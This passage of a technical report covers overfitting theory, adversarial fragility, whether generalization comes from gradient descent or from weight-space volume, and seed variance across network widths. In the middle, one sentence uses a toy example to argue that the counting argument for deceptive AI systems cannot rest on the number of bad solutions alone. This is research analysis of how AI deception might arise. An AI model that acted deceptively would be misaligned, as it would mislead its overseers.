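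For p = 1, where the norm is the sum of absolute weights, the shape of the input distribution also matters. Koehler and colleagues proved benign overfitting for this norm in particular settings with Gaussian inputs. Barzilai and Shamir show that it can fail when each feature is a random sign times a constant, with the excess error growing at least in proportion to ln n with some fixed probability. This is relevant to feature learning because, in the earlier model with squared weights, training from very small weights approximately minimized this norm.

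Proofs for neural networks cover restricted cases:

- **Lazy training.** The theorem on effective ranks does not apply directly, because the features of a lazily trained network are not transformations of independent components. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin analyze two-layer networks with a fixed random first layer, and networks linearized around their starting weights. In these, the simple part consists of polynomials of low degree, and the remaining directions absorb the noise.
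- **Two-layer networks on high-dimensional data.** Mallinar and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Frei and coauthors that two-layer networks can fit noisy data exactly with nearly optimal test error on certain distributions. It requires the number of examples to be at most of the same order as the input dimension. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each.
- **Networks with spikes built in.** *Mind the spikes* (2023) keeps the dimension fixed and adds a spike component to the activation function of very wide networks. The test error of such networks can approach the best possible, but only because the altered units let the function rise to a noisy answer and return quickly.

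### Harm at particular inputs

A model with low average error can still make large errors on inputs that are rare or deliberately chosen. The spiky part of an exact fit makes it easy for an attacker to find adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make the model fail.

In the million-feature model with T = 10, suppose the noise has variance 1. To fit it, the weights on the weak features must have a squared length of about 1,000/10 = 100, or a length of about 10. A typical input has length 4.5. If we shift it by 0.1 in a random direction, the spiky part of the prediction changes by only about 0.001. If we shift it by 0.1 along the weights on the weak features, the prediction changes by 1, although the correct answer does not change. The average squared error from these weights on new inputs is only 0.001, because typical inputs hardly vary in that direction.

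This conflict is general for exact fits. The signal survives only if T is small compared with n, but the squared length of the spiky weights is about s²n/T, which grows as T/n shrinks. Hao and Zhang (2024) prove in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* that as n grows, the minimum-norm solution's ordinary excess error goes to zero while its error under an attack of any fixed size grows without limit. Provided the noise does not shrink too fast, this holds even if the true function is robust. Without noise, the solution can't be longer than the true weight vector, so the vulnerability comes from fitting noise. They report similar results for two-layer networks in lazy training.

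They also show that under further conditions, no ridge penalty makes both kinds of error small. One condition is that the true weights do not shrink too quickly in the weaker directions. The million-feature example doesn't meet this condition, because all of its signal lies in ten strong directions. There, a ridge penalty of 100 shortens the weights on the weak features from 10 to about 0.9 and loses only about 1 percent of the signal's variance, though the model no longer fits the data exactly.

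A simpler argument applies to classifiers. A model that fits a mislabeled training image gives the wrong answer at that image, so a small change to a nearby test image can make the model misclassify it. If 1 percent of the labels are wrong and 500 training images lie within an attacker's reach of a test image, the chance that at least one of them is mislabeled is 99 percent. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) shows that as the training set grows, the misclassified inputs of such a model come arbitrarily close to every possible input, even while its test error approaches the best possible. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) extends the guarantee of high adversarial error to every classifier that exactly fits uniformly random label noise, for any distribution whose inputs lie in a bounded region. Its experiments suggest that real labeling mistakes do less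 harm than random ones at the same rate.

Experiments with trained networks show the same effect. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), fitting flipped labels raised test error, and adversarial error even more. In one run, the network had a fairly good boundary between the classes by iteration 20. By iteration 160 it had also fitted the wrong labels and had many more adversarial examples.

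A model that fits noise can still resist attacks. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) study adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to fool it. They prove that, for data from two overlapping clusters, a linear classifier trained this way can fit noisy labels and still have nearly optimal ordinary and adversarial error if the attacks are moderate in size. Hao and Zhang describe this as a result for low noise. The result is compatible with the argument about mislabeled neighbors, because in high dimensions a moderate attack may be too small to move a test input to any mislabeled training example.

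## Whether the preference comes from training or from the space of weights

So far, this report has used the training method to explain why networks that fit their training data exactly can also generalize well. Another possible explanation is that good fits are very common. According to the volume hypothesis, among the weight settings that fit the data, those that generalize well fill most of the space, so almost any method of reaching zero training error would find one. If this is true, good generalization comes mostly from the architecture.

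Some weight settings fit the training data exactly but generalize poorly, and gradient descent can reach them. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on partly random labels. These networks also fit all the images whose labels stayed correct, so each is a bad exact fit to that smaller, clean training set. The volume hypothesis depends on how much of the weight space such settings occupy. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), Huang and colleagues suggested in 2020 that they occupy comparatively little.

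### Counting functions and counting weights

Different weight settings can compute the same function, so picking a function at random differs from picking weights at random. For example, a network might have one input x and a few hidden ReLU units, each with an incoming and an outgoing weight that can be −1, 0 or 1. Each unit then has nine possible settings. Five of them include a zero weight, so the unit outputs zero for every input, while the other four compute four different functions.

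Suppose the true function is zero everywhere and the only training example is x = 1 with answer 0. An exact fit must be zero for all positive inputs, but it can slope up or down for negative ones.

| Hidden units | Weight settings | Functions | Settings that fit | Functions that fit | Share of fitting settings that compute zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 71 percent |
| 2 | 81 | 13 | 51 | 5 | 57 percent |
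| 3 | 729 | 25 | 385 | 7 | 48 percent |

With three units, choosing at random among the seven functions that fit the data gives the zero function 14 percent of the time. Choosing at random among the weight settings that fit the data gives it 48 percent of the time, because many settings compute zero and few compute a steep slope.

Networks with continuous weights have the same redundancy. Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, describe copying a hidden unit and splitting its outgoing weight between the two copies. The function stays the same whether the split is 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.9 and 0.1. A function that needs few units leaves more spare units to copy or switch off. They also report that, once networks are wide enough, wider ones are more likely to start near a setting of the weights that computes the target. However,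 the volume hypothesis compares good settings with bad ones that fit the same data, and the number of bad ones may grow too.

Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, makes the same distinction for rules that classify black-and-white images of 784 pixels. There are 2 to the power of 2⁷⁸⁴ such rules. Of those that fit a million labeled images, nearly all are right on only about half of the remaining images. But people usually build a rule out of parts. If we build a large random tree of AND and OR gates, it computes a given target with probability at least

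¼ × (1/6,272)ᴸ,

where L is the number of gates in the smallest tree for that target. Simple rules are therefore far more likely than complicated ones, although every step of the construction treats its options equally.

Pakman and colleagues describe two studies that found a similar bias in networks. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard and colleagues, 2025) found that the probability of getting a function from random weights can fall roughly exponentially with measures of the function's complexity. If each extra bit of description halved the probability, a function with a 20-bit description would be about a thousand times as likely as one with a 30-bit description. Mingard and colleagues also found that changing the network's settings to make its behavior more chaotic weakened the bias and harmed generalization. *Neural Redshift* (Teney and colleagues, 2024) found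 that, before any training, most choices of weights give functions of a characteristic complexity, which is often low.

Great depth can produce an extreme version of this bias. Berchenko considers ReLU networks with no bias terms and random weights drawn symmetrically around zero. If each layer has five units, all the units in a layer output zero on a given input with probability 1/32, and every later layer then outputs zero too. This happens within 100 layers in about 96 percent of random networks. It almost never happens with 50 units per layer, so width and depth favor simple functions in different ways.

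Pakman and colleagues regard this simplicity bias as more fundamental than volume, because whether a fit "generalizes well" depends on the task as well as the network. Random weights favor good fits only if the target is simple in the way the architecture favors.

### How many examples random sampling needs

Researchers test the volume hypothesis with a procedure called guess and check, in which they draw random weights until a set fits every training example. This selects exact fits in proportion to how likely the random draw is to produce them, without using gradients.

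Suppose that a random draw computes the target function with probability q, and that the labels contain no noise. We want the returned network to have a true error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of examples this takes grows with ln(1/q), for the following reasons:

1. Imagine listing random networks before seeing any data. Guess and check returns the first one on the list that fits.
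2. The chance that the target is missing from the first T networks is (1 − q)ᵀ, which is at most e^(−qT). If T = ln(2/δ)/q, that chance is at most δ/2, so the search almost always ends within the first T networks.
3. A network with a true error above ε fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn).
4. The chance that any of the first T networks is this bad and still fits is therefore at most T × e^(−εn). This is at most δ/2 once

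n ≥ [ln(1/q) + ln(2/δ) + ln ln(2/δ)] / ε.

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, prove a bound of this form with slightly different constants. If one random network in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ computes the target, about 7,000 examples are enough for 90 percent accuracy with 95 percent probability. The procedure would take too many draws to run, but the argument concerns what it would return. The term ln(1/q) plays the same role as ln(1/P) in the compression bounds Wilson uses.

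For Berchenko's random trees, a million images are enough for 90 percent accuracy if the target needs no more than about 11,000 gates. His own rougher estimate, which leaves out constants, puts the limit at 350,000 gates. Neither limit depends on the size of the trees, provided they are large, so added capacity does no harm in this case.

### How the guarantees change with network size

Buzaglo and colleagues bound q for networks whose weights take a limited number of values, including zero. They assume a small network, the teacher, computes the true labels. Suppose the teacher has 100 inputs and 10 hidden units, the larger network has 1,000 hidden units, and each weight takes one of 16 values. The larger network matches the teacher if 10 of its hidden units have the same weights as the teacher's units and the other 990 have an outgoing weight of zero. This fixes only 2,000 of the larger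 network's 101,000 weights, and the rest can take any of the 16 values.

Then ln(1/q) is at most 2,000 × ln 16, or about 5,500, and about 55,500 examples are enough for 90 percent accuracy. If all 101,000 weights had to take particular values, the bound would be 2.8 million examples. With 100,000 examples, the bad fits make up less than one part in 10³⁰⁰ of all exact fits, except on very unlikely training sets. Widening the network to 10,000 hidden units raises the number of examples that is enough to about 305,000, because one more weight must be zero for each extra unit.

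Switching off an extra unit in a deeper network requires setting more weights to zero, because all the unit's outgoing weights must be zero. If each unit has its own scaling weight, only that one weight has to be zero.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that a small "teacher" network labels the data perfectly. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that their bound would match ResNet18's error of about 30 percent on ImageNet if the teacher had an eighth of ResNet18's channels, or roughly 241,000 weights. Nobody has found such a teacher, and even on MNIST no network has reached zero test error.

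Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extend the argument to deep networks with continuous weights. A continuous weight is exactly zero with probability zero, so they show instead that weight settings close to a copy of the teacher compute nearly the same function as the teacher. If the teacher has width w and depth d and the larger network has width W and depth D, their error bound is about wdWD/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. When a share ε of the labels is wrong, one version of the bound, for depth that grows with the data, is about Wε. For a network of width 100 and 1 percent corrupted labels, that bound is about 1, which is too large to be informative.

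Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, look for the number of training examples at which almost every exact fit equals the teacher everywhere. Each new example adds an equation that the weights must satisfy, which lowers the dimension of the set of bad fits, those that differ from the teacher somewhere. Once that dimension falls below the dimension of the set of weights that compute the teacher, the bad fits have zero volume. For deep linear networks, they prove that it is enough to have one more example than the teacher has parameters, whatever the size of the larger network.

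This independence from size comes from the data rather than from volume. Any 101 examples in general position determine a linear function of 100 inputs plus a constant. The teacher always has at least 101 parameters, so at the theorem's threshold the teacher's function is the only linear one that fits. The theorem is not trivial in this way for nonlinear networks, but for them the sufficient number of examples grows with the width of the larger network.

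All these results give upper limits on how many examples random sampling needs, so a limit that grows with width doesn't prove that random fits get worse as networks widen.

### Random sampling against gradient descent

In a linear model, training by gradient descent and keeping only random draws that fit the data give the same distribution of final weights, if both start from independent Gaussian weights with equal variance. The part of these weights along the training inputs is then independent of the part in the unconstrained directions. Both methods fix the first part and leave the second random, so the final weights are the minimum-norm solution plus a random remainder.

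Berchenko argues that this equivalence also holds for infinitely wide networks in lazy training. The equivalence is exact when training changes only the output layer. When all layers change, training follows the neural tangent kernel, which generally differs from the kernel that describes random networks. To separate the effects of training and architecture, researchers have therefore mostly compared networks of ordinary size.

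In *Loss landscapes are all you need*, Chiang and colleagues (2022) compared small image networks found by guess and check with ones trained by SGD. Test accuracy was similar among networks with similar training loss, after normalizing for the size of the weights. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the architecture matters more than the optimizer.

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) attributes this similarity to the starting weights, which Chiang and colleagues drew uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights that large produce large outputs, so the loss is almost zero as soon as every training example is classified correctly. The gradient then nearly vanishes, and SGD stops with a small margin. Guess and check doesn't have this problem, because multiplying all the weights of a layer by a positive number doesn't change the classes these networks predict.

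Peleg and Hein used 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7 and collected 2,000 networks each from SGD and random sampling, all with perfect training accuracy. With the large starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6 percent for SGD and 82.8 percent for random sampling. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 percent and random sampling did not improve. SGD clearly adds something, but random sampling achieves most of the gain over guessing. Guessing would give about 50 percent, which random sampling beats by about 33 points and SGD with standard starting weights beats by about 46.

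Across their experiments, widening the network improved the results of SGD and left those of random sampling mostly unchanged, while deepening it made both worse. They attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, though they don't claim that depth is always harmful.

Guess and check is feasible only with very little data. A classifier that flips coins would match 16 two-class labels about once in 65,000 tries, and 32 labels about once in 4 billion. For larger datasets, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*, used methods from molecular simulation to estimate how much of the weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance. According to Pakman and colleagues, in many models the low-loss weights were most common at test performance similar to or better than that of carefully tuned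 SGD. In one example, this advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

### The effect of more data

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the two sides disagreed because they used different amounts of data. They studied networks whose weights are each −1 or +1, so volume can be measured by counting weight settings. The base model has 75,958 weights, with one convolutional layer and 64 hidden units. The deeper model adds a second convolutional layer, and the wider one has 128 hidden units and 151,862 weights.

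They used the Wang–Landau algorithm from physics, which estimates how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm changes a few weights at a time and favors moves to combinations with low current estimates. Each visit to a combination raises its estimate. When the algorithm visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are close to the true relative counts. The longest run took almost four weeks.

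The number of weight settings that fit exactly fell rapidly on either side of one test accuracy, so a random exact fit would almost certainly have close to that accuracy. The table gives that accuracy in percent and how many percentage points higher the accuracy was with full-batch gradient descent (GD) and SGD. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing in ten classes.

| Training examples | Model | MNIST, random fit | GD lead | SGD lead | Fashion-MNIST, random fit | GD lead | SGD lead |
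|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Base | 28.5 | 30.2 | 27.4 | 31.7 | 27.1 | 24.6 |
| 30 | Deeper | 29.5 | 25.7 | 16.7 | 32.4 | 21.2 | 17.5 |
| 30 | Wider | 30.9 | 28.6 | 27.1 | 33.4 | 27.8 | 25.6 |
| 300 | Base | 66.6 | 16.6 | 11.7 | 62.1 | 14.4 | 7.3 |
| 300 | Deeper | 70.5 | 8.3 | 6.5 | 61.5 | 11.3 | 6.1 |
| 300 | Wider | 68.7 | 15.4 | 14.9 | 62.0 | 15.5 | 14.9 |
| 600 | Base | 75.0 | 13.5 | 6.7 | 67.3 | 9.1 | 8.4 |
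| 600 | Deeper | 72.9 | 12.6 | 7.1 | 65.6 | 5.4 | 6.8 |
| 600 | Wider | 77.1 | 11.9 | 10.2 | 68.1 | 11.5 | 11.7 |

All twelve leads were smaller with 600 examples than with 30, but four of them grew between 300 and 600. Some of these changes are smaller than the variation between training runs, which reached 8 points for SGD on the base model with 300 MNIST images.

Gradient descent's leads also shrink partly because accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent. With 30 MNIST examples, the base model's random fits made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 they made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The evidence that random sampling catches up is therefore mixed, and 600 examples is still a small dataset.

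The wider model's random fits were more accurate than the base model's in five of the six comparisons, and almost equal in the other. Peleg and Hein had found that width had little effect on random sampling. But with 300 or 600 examples, gradient descent's lead over random sampling was also larger for the wider model in six of eight comparisons, so width seems to have helped gradient descent more than it helped random sampling.

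### Width and depth in matrix factorization

In matrix factorization, the effects of width and depth on random sampling can be proved. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) considers the case where the target matrix has low rank and the training data are measurements of it.

Suppose the target is a two-by-two table with 0.5 in every position, and we know three of the entries. The table has rank one, so the missing entry must equal 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.5. In a product of two random matrices, each entry is a sum with one term per hidden unit. As the number of units grows and the weights shrink to keep the sums steady, the entries approach independent Gaussian variables. The three known entries then carry no information about the fourth, whose distribution stays centered on zero whatever their values.

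Alexander and colleagues prove that, as width grows, guess and check becomes no better than drawing one random network and ignoring the data. For Gaussian weights, the difference shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. The theorem also covers nonlinear units whose response to −x is the negative of their response to x. An earlier theorem they cite shows that gradient descent, by contrast, recovers the target with a probability that approaches 1 as width grows, provided that the model is a two-layer linear factorization, the weights start very small and the measurements are suitable.

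Depth has the opposite effect on guess and check. Multiplying many random matrices stretches some directions much more than others, so the product, rescaled to a fixed size, is nearly rank one. So almost every random draw that fits the known entries above has a missing entry close to 0.5. For linear networks and a rank-one target, Alexander and colleagues prove that the probability of a bad fit falls at least as fast as one over the depth.

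Experiments on five-by-five tables of rank one with 15 measurements confirmed both trends. In the linear and tanh networks, gradient descent did well at every width, while guess and check fell to chance as width grew. Guess and check improved as depth rose to ten layers. This improvement depends on the bias matching the target, because a preference for rank one would not help with a high-rank target.

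The width result doesn't carry over directly to images. In this model, each column of the table acts as a separate input at right angles to the others, and a wide random network of this kind gives unrelated outputs for such inputs. Two photographs usually overlap, so a wide random network's outputs for them are related, and fitting one affects the prediction for the other. Random fits in wide image networks can therefore stay well above chance.

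### Do more bad solutions matter?

If training selected fits by their volume in weight space, the number of bad fits would matter only through their share of that space. In the example with weights of −1, 0 and 1, that share rises from 29 percent with one unit to 52 percent with three. In wide matrix factorization, bad fits make up almost as large a share of the exact fits as of random draws that ignore the data. In the image experiments, however, random fits stayed about as accurate or improved slightly as the network widened. Selection by volume therefore does not make added width harmful in general, but it also gives no general reason to expect width to determine what a network learns.

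With gradient descent, the number of bad fits can grow without changing what the network learns. Suppose the three-unit network has continuous weights that start between −0.01 and 0.01, and we train it on the same example, x = 1 with answer 0. A unit with a negative incoming weight outputs zero on this example, so its gradient is zero and it never changes. Only these units respond to negative inputs, and together they contribute at most 0.0003 to the prediction at x = −1. Every run therefore ends close to the zero function, however many other functions fit, so the counting argument about deceptive AI systems cannot rest on the number of bad solutions alone.

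Whether the zero function is correct depends on the task. If the test inputs are all positive, every exact fit in the example has zero test error. But if the true function is zero for positive inputs and −x for negative ones, gradient descent from small weights predicts almost 0 at x = −1 in every run, when the correct answer is 1. Picking one of the 385 exact fits at random would give the right answer 22 percent of the time.

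## Whether wider networks agree more from run to run

Every run of the three-unit network ends near the same function because its weights start close to zero. Practical networks start from larger random weights, and two runs on the same data can end at different functions. Greater width could make those functions more similar or more different, even on new inputs that resemble the training data.

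### Equal errors, different predictions

Suppose the correct answer for a new input is 0. A network trained on dataset A predicts 1 with the first seed and −1 with the second. Both runs have a squared error of 1, but their predictions are 2 apart. If both had predicted 1, each error would still be 1 and the runs would agree. Averaging the two runs' predictions distinguishes these cases, because the average has a squared error of 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

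The bias-variance decomposition makes this precise. Averaged over training sets and seeds,

expected squared error = noise in the test answers + bias² + variance.

The bias is the distance between the average prediction and the noise-free answer, and the variance is the average squared distance of individual predictions from that average. Noise in the training labels adds to the variance because each training set contains different noise.

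*A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (Neal, Mittal and colleagues, 2018) splits the variance into two parts. One is the variance across seeds with the training set held fixed, averaged over training sets. The other is the variance across training sets after averaging over seeds. The first part measures how much runs disagree, because the mean squared difference between two runs on the same data is twice that variance.

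### Measured variance against width

Neal and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer, without explicit regularization, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers. To separate the variance due to the random seed from the variance due to the training set, they trained 100 networks at each width, using ten seeds on each of ten resampled training sets. Once the networks were overparameterized, the variance across seeds fell as width grew. The variance across training sets rose slowly and leveled off, so it made up most of the variance that remained in wide networks. They also fitted networks of twelve widths, from 5 to 10,000 units, to 80 noisy points from a sine wave. The 100 curves they plotted for each width became more alike as width grew.

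Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, found that variance first rises and then falls with width. They trained ResNet34s on separate halves of CIFAR-10, 25,000 images each, with between 2 and 64 channels in the first group of layers (16 is standard). The bias fell throughout and was larger than the variance, so test error also fell steadily. Label noise raised the variance enough to produce double descent. Each pair of networks differed in both data and seed, so these measurements don't show how much of the later fall in variance came from agreement between seeds.

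Their theoretical model does isolate the effect of the random seed. It is a two-layer linear network with d inputs, p hidden units and a random, untrained first layer. The training labels have no noise, and there are far more training examples than inputs. With this much data, all the variance comes from the random first layer. When the ridge penalty is negligible and g = p/d is below 1, the variance is g(1 − g) and the total error is 1 − g. Both are scaled so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

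| Hidden units per input, g | Variance across seeds | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 1 or more | 0 | 0 |

The networks at g = 0.1 and g = 0.9 agree equally well. The narrow ones agree because they all predict values near zero, and the wide ones because they have nearly all learned the right function.

Both teams found that adding depth, by contrast, raises variance, though the increase can be small. In Neal and colleagues' most carefully initialized networks, going from 25 to 200 layers raised test error by only about 0.1 percentage points.

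### How fast the differences shrink

Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, measured how far individual runs were from the average of 20 runs. In their main experiment, five-layer networks classified 10,000 MNIST digits, each reduced to ten numbers, as odd or even. Past the interpolation threshold, the typical distance from the average fell roughly as N^(−1/4), where N is the number of parameters. At fixed depth, N grows as the square of the width, so halving the distance takes about four times the width, or 16 times the parameters.

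The extra test error caused by these differences between runs shrank as N^(−1/2), because a small shift in the boundary between classes raises the error in proportion to the square of the shift. When the team averaged the outputs of all 20 networks, test error was almost flat past the threshold. So larger networks did better in this experiment mainly because each run came closer to the average of all runs.

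Averaging worked even better for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Single networks just past the threshold, with 40 to 64 channels, were 67 to 72 percent accurate, and the widest single networks reached a little under 77.5 percent. An average of 20 networks with 64 channels reached about 80.7 percent. The widest networks differed less between runs, but the function they approached was less accurate than this average.

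### Seeds and the double descent peak

Suppose that the network from the first example is also trained on dataset B, where the two seeds swap predictions.

| | First seed | Second seed | Average over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Dataset B | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average over datasets | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This variance comes from an interaction in which the effect of the seed depends on the data, so averaging over either seeds or datasets removes it. Neal and colleagues average over seeds first and therefore attribute all of it to the seed, but they would attribute it all to the data if they averaged over datasets first.

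Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, give the interaction its own term:

variance = seed alone + data alone + interaction.

They calculate each term for regression on random features, where the seed sets a fixed first layer and training changes only the output weights. The numbers of inputs, examples and hidden units grow in proportion. At the interpolation threshold, the interaction grows without limit while the bias and the other two terms stay finite. This happens even without label noise, though noise makes the peak worse.

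Averaging over many seeds or many training sets therefore removes the peak. With ten seeds on each of ten training sets, the interaction falls to a hundredth, while the seed term and the data term each fall to a tenth.

Two runs on the same data differ through both the seed term and the interaction, so the first part of Neal and colleagues' decomposition is still the right measure of agreement. Added capacity can therefore make runs with different seeds differ more as a model approaches the threshold, and makes them agree more only beyond it. Geiger and colleagues observed the variance of their trained networks peak at the threshold.

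### Two infinite-width limits

Do the differences between seeds eventually vanish, or do they level off? The answer depends on how the output and the learning rate scale with width. Take a network with one hidden layer of n units,

f(x) = n^(−a) × [v₁φ(u₁x) + … + vₙφ(uₙx)],

where φ is the nonlinear response of a unit and all the weights u and v start as independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one. Because the terms have random signs, their sum is typically about √n in size. Dividing by √n (a = ½) leaves a random starting output of constant size. Dividing by n (a = 1) leaves one of about 1/√n, which vanishes as the network widens.

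Smaller outputs also mean smaller gradients, so the second choice needs a learning rate n times as large.

| | Lazy scaling, a = ½ | Feature-learning scaling, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Constant | Proportional to n |
| Typical starting output | Constant | 1/√n |
| Change in each output weight per step | 1/√n | Constant |
| Change in output per step | Constant | Constant |

The network can learn under both scalings, but under the first, each weight moves less as the network widens. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extend this analysis to deep networks. They prove that every scaling in a broad family leads to either a feature-learning limit or a lazy one, but not both, provided training is stable and changes the function. In every feature-learning limit, the network's output starts at exactly zero. They also propose the maximal update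 parameterization (µP), which lets every layer learn as much as possible without making training unstable. The default scaling in common software leads to the lazy limit when the learning rate is small enough for stability, although finite-width networks that use this scaling can still learn features.

In the lazy limit, each update is a fixed function of the network's current outputs and the loss, as *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) describes. With the same batches, all remaining randomness comes from the starting function f₀. For squared loss and one training example with input x₁ and answer y, training ends at

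f(x) = f₀(x) + r(x) × (y − f₀(x₁)),

where r(x) is the tangent kernel's measure of how strongly fitting x₁ affects the prediction at x. It equals 1 at x₁ itself.

Suppose y = 1 and r = 0.5 at some new input. One seed starts with outputs of 0.4 at x₁ and 0.6 at the new input, where it ends at 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Another starts at −0.2 and −0.4, and ends at −0.4 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.2. Both fit the training example exactly, and extra width would not close the gap. Where r is zero, training never changes the starting output. Starting weights persist in the same way in linear regression.

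The differences between runs that Geiger and colleagues measured should therefore eventually level off as width grows. They say the remaining difference was negligible in their experiments, which used a large dataset and small starting outputs. Subtracting the starting function from the network's output removes this difference, and it did not qualitatively change their results. With the subtraction, two infinitely wide lazy networks would learn the same function, so the remaining difference comes from the random starting function rather than from lazy training itself.

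Neal and colleagues prove a bound on the variance from starting weights under strong assumptions. Training must leave some directions in weight space untouched and always reach the same point in the others. The bound is proportional to L²/N, where L is the fastest rate at which the prediction can change along the untouched directions, so it goes to zero as N grows only if L grows more slowly than √N. A linear model whose input length grows as √N fails this condition.

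In the feature-learning limit, the trained function is deterministic for a given data order. The output is an average over units, and Yang and Hu show that in a very wide layer the units behave roughly like independent draws from one distribution at every stage of training. With infinitely many units, random differences in the starting weights average out. Runs can still differ if they see the data in a different order, because different batches lead to different updates. The theorem applies when the number of training steps stays fixed as the width grows.

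### Consistency across widths

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested whether practical networks come close to this limit. They trained networks with µP, mostly on data that was new at every step, and compared their losses and their outputs on individual test examples. If a network's outputs stop changing as it widens, both the differences between seeds and the systematic effect of width must be small.

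| Network and data | Width at which outputs were nearly consistent | Training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet on CIFAR-5m, five million images | 128 | One pass |
| ResNet on ImageNet | About 512 | Four passes, with heavy augmentation |
| Transformer on Wikitext-103, a text dataset | About 4,000 | One pass |

The networks' internal features and attention patterns also converged. Vyas and colleagues did not see the same consistency with lazy scaling.

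On the harder tasks, narrow networks matched wide ones early in training and then fell behind, so the width needed for consistency grew with training time. The variance across seeds was inversely proportional to width, which matches Geiger and colleagues' rate. But most of the gap between narrow and wide networks came from bias. An average of many narrow networks still did worse than a single wide one, so narrow networks can agree fairly well on a function that differs from the one wide networks learn.

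This seems to conflict with the CIFAR-10 result in which 20 medium-sized networks together beat the widest single ones. But Geiger and colleagues repeated a fixed training set many times, and Vyas and colleagues suspect that ensembles of narrower networks can do better only when training data are repeated. In an example they found, with 50,000 images and noisy labels on half of them, some ensembles of narrower networks did better than ensembles of wider ones, and single networks varied much more with the seed than they did on clean data.

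When networks trained for repeated passes over 200,000 clean images, the differences on test images still came close to zero at large widths. Differences in training loss did not, although the losses themselves were tiny. Repetition alone therefore did not prevent agreement on test images, while noisy labels did much more harm.

### How long networks remember their initialization

The lazy limit suggests that starting weights can matter however long training lasts. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this by multiplying the random starting weights of ResNets by factors from 0.1 to 2.5. For each factor, they averaged the test accuracy on CIFAR-10 over ten seeds. They call the gap between the best and worst averages "initialization memory".

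A nine-layer ResNet trained with plain SGD, a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 reached 85.0 percent test accuracy from the smallest starting weights and 58.6 percent from the largest. All the networks fitted more than 99.5 percent of their training images. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 barely changed the gap. Under the same conditions, the gap was only 4 to 5 points with Adam, AdamW (a version of Adam with weight decay) and Muon.

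For SGD without weight decay, Das and colleagues propose measuring forgetting by the sum of the squared learning rates over all steps, divided by the batch size. They argue that the number of epochs is the wrong measure. Cutting the batch size from 128 to 16 multiplies their measure by 64 over the same number of epochs, because there are eight times as many steps and each counts eight times as much. The next table compares the measure with their results, assuming equal numbers of epochs and the same learning-rate schedule.

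| Starting learning rate | Batch size | Proposed measure, relative to first row | Accuracy gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 128 | 1 | 26.5 |
| 0.001 | 16 | 64 | 22.8 |
| 0.01 | 128 | 100 | 23.8 |
| 0.01 | 16 | 6,400 | 9.7 |
| 0.1 | 128 | 10,000 | 8.1 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 640,000 | 4.5 |

The gap shrinks as the measure grows, apart from a one-point reversal between the second and third rows.

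Weight decay erases the starting weights more directly. A weight that the loss doesn't affect is multiplied by about e^(−λS) over training, where λ is the strength of the decay and S is the sum of the learning rates. With λ = 0.01 and 100,000 steps at an average rate of 0.005, less than 1 percent of the starting value remains. In the experiments, adding weight decay of this strength to SGD with a starting learning rate of 0.01 cut the gap to 0.3 points. A standard recipe with a high learning rate, momentum, weight decay and augmentation left no measurable gap and reached 94.2 percent test accuracy.

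These experiments test how much influence the starting scale retains, and scale is only one property of the starting weights. Equal accuracy also doesn't guarantee that runs agree. The ResNets normalize the outputs of their convolutional layers, so multiplying those layers' weights by 25 leaves the function nearly unchanged but makes each SGD step about 625 times smaller relative to the weights. Part of the gap may therefore come from smaller effective steps rather than from a lasting influence of the starting function. Das and colleagues did not vary width, so it remains open whether this influence fades faster in wider networks.

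### When width is enough

The effect of width on differences between seeds depends on the setting:

| Setting | Differences between seeds as width grows | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
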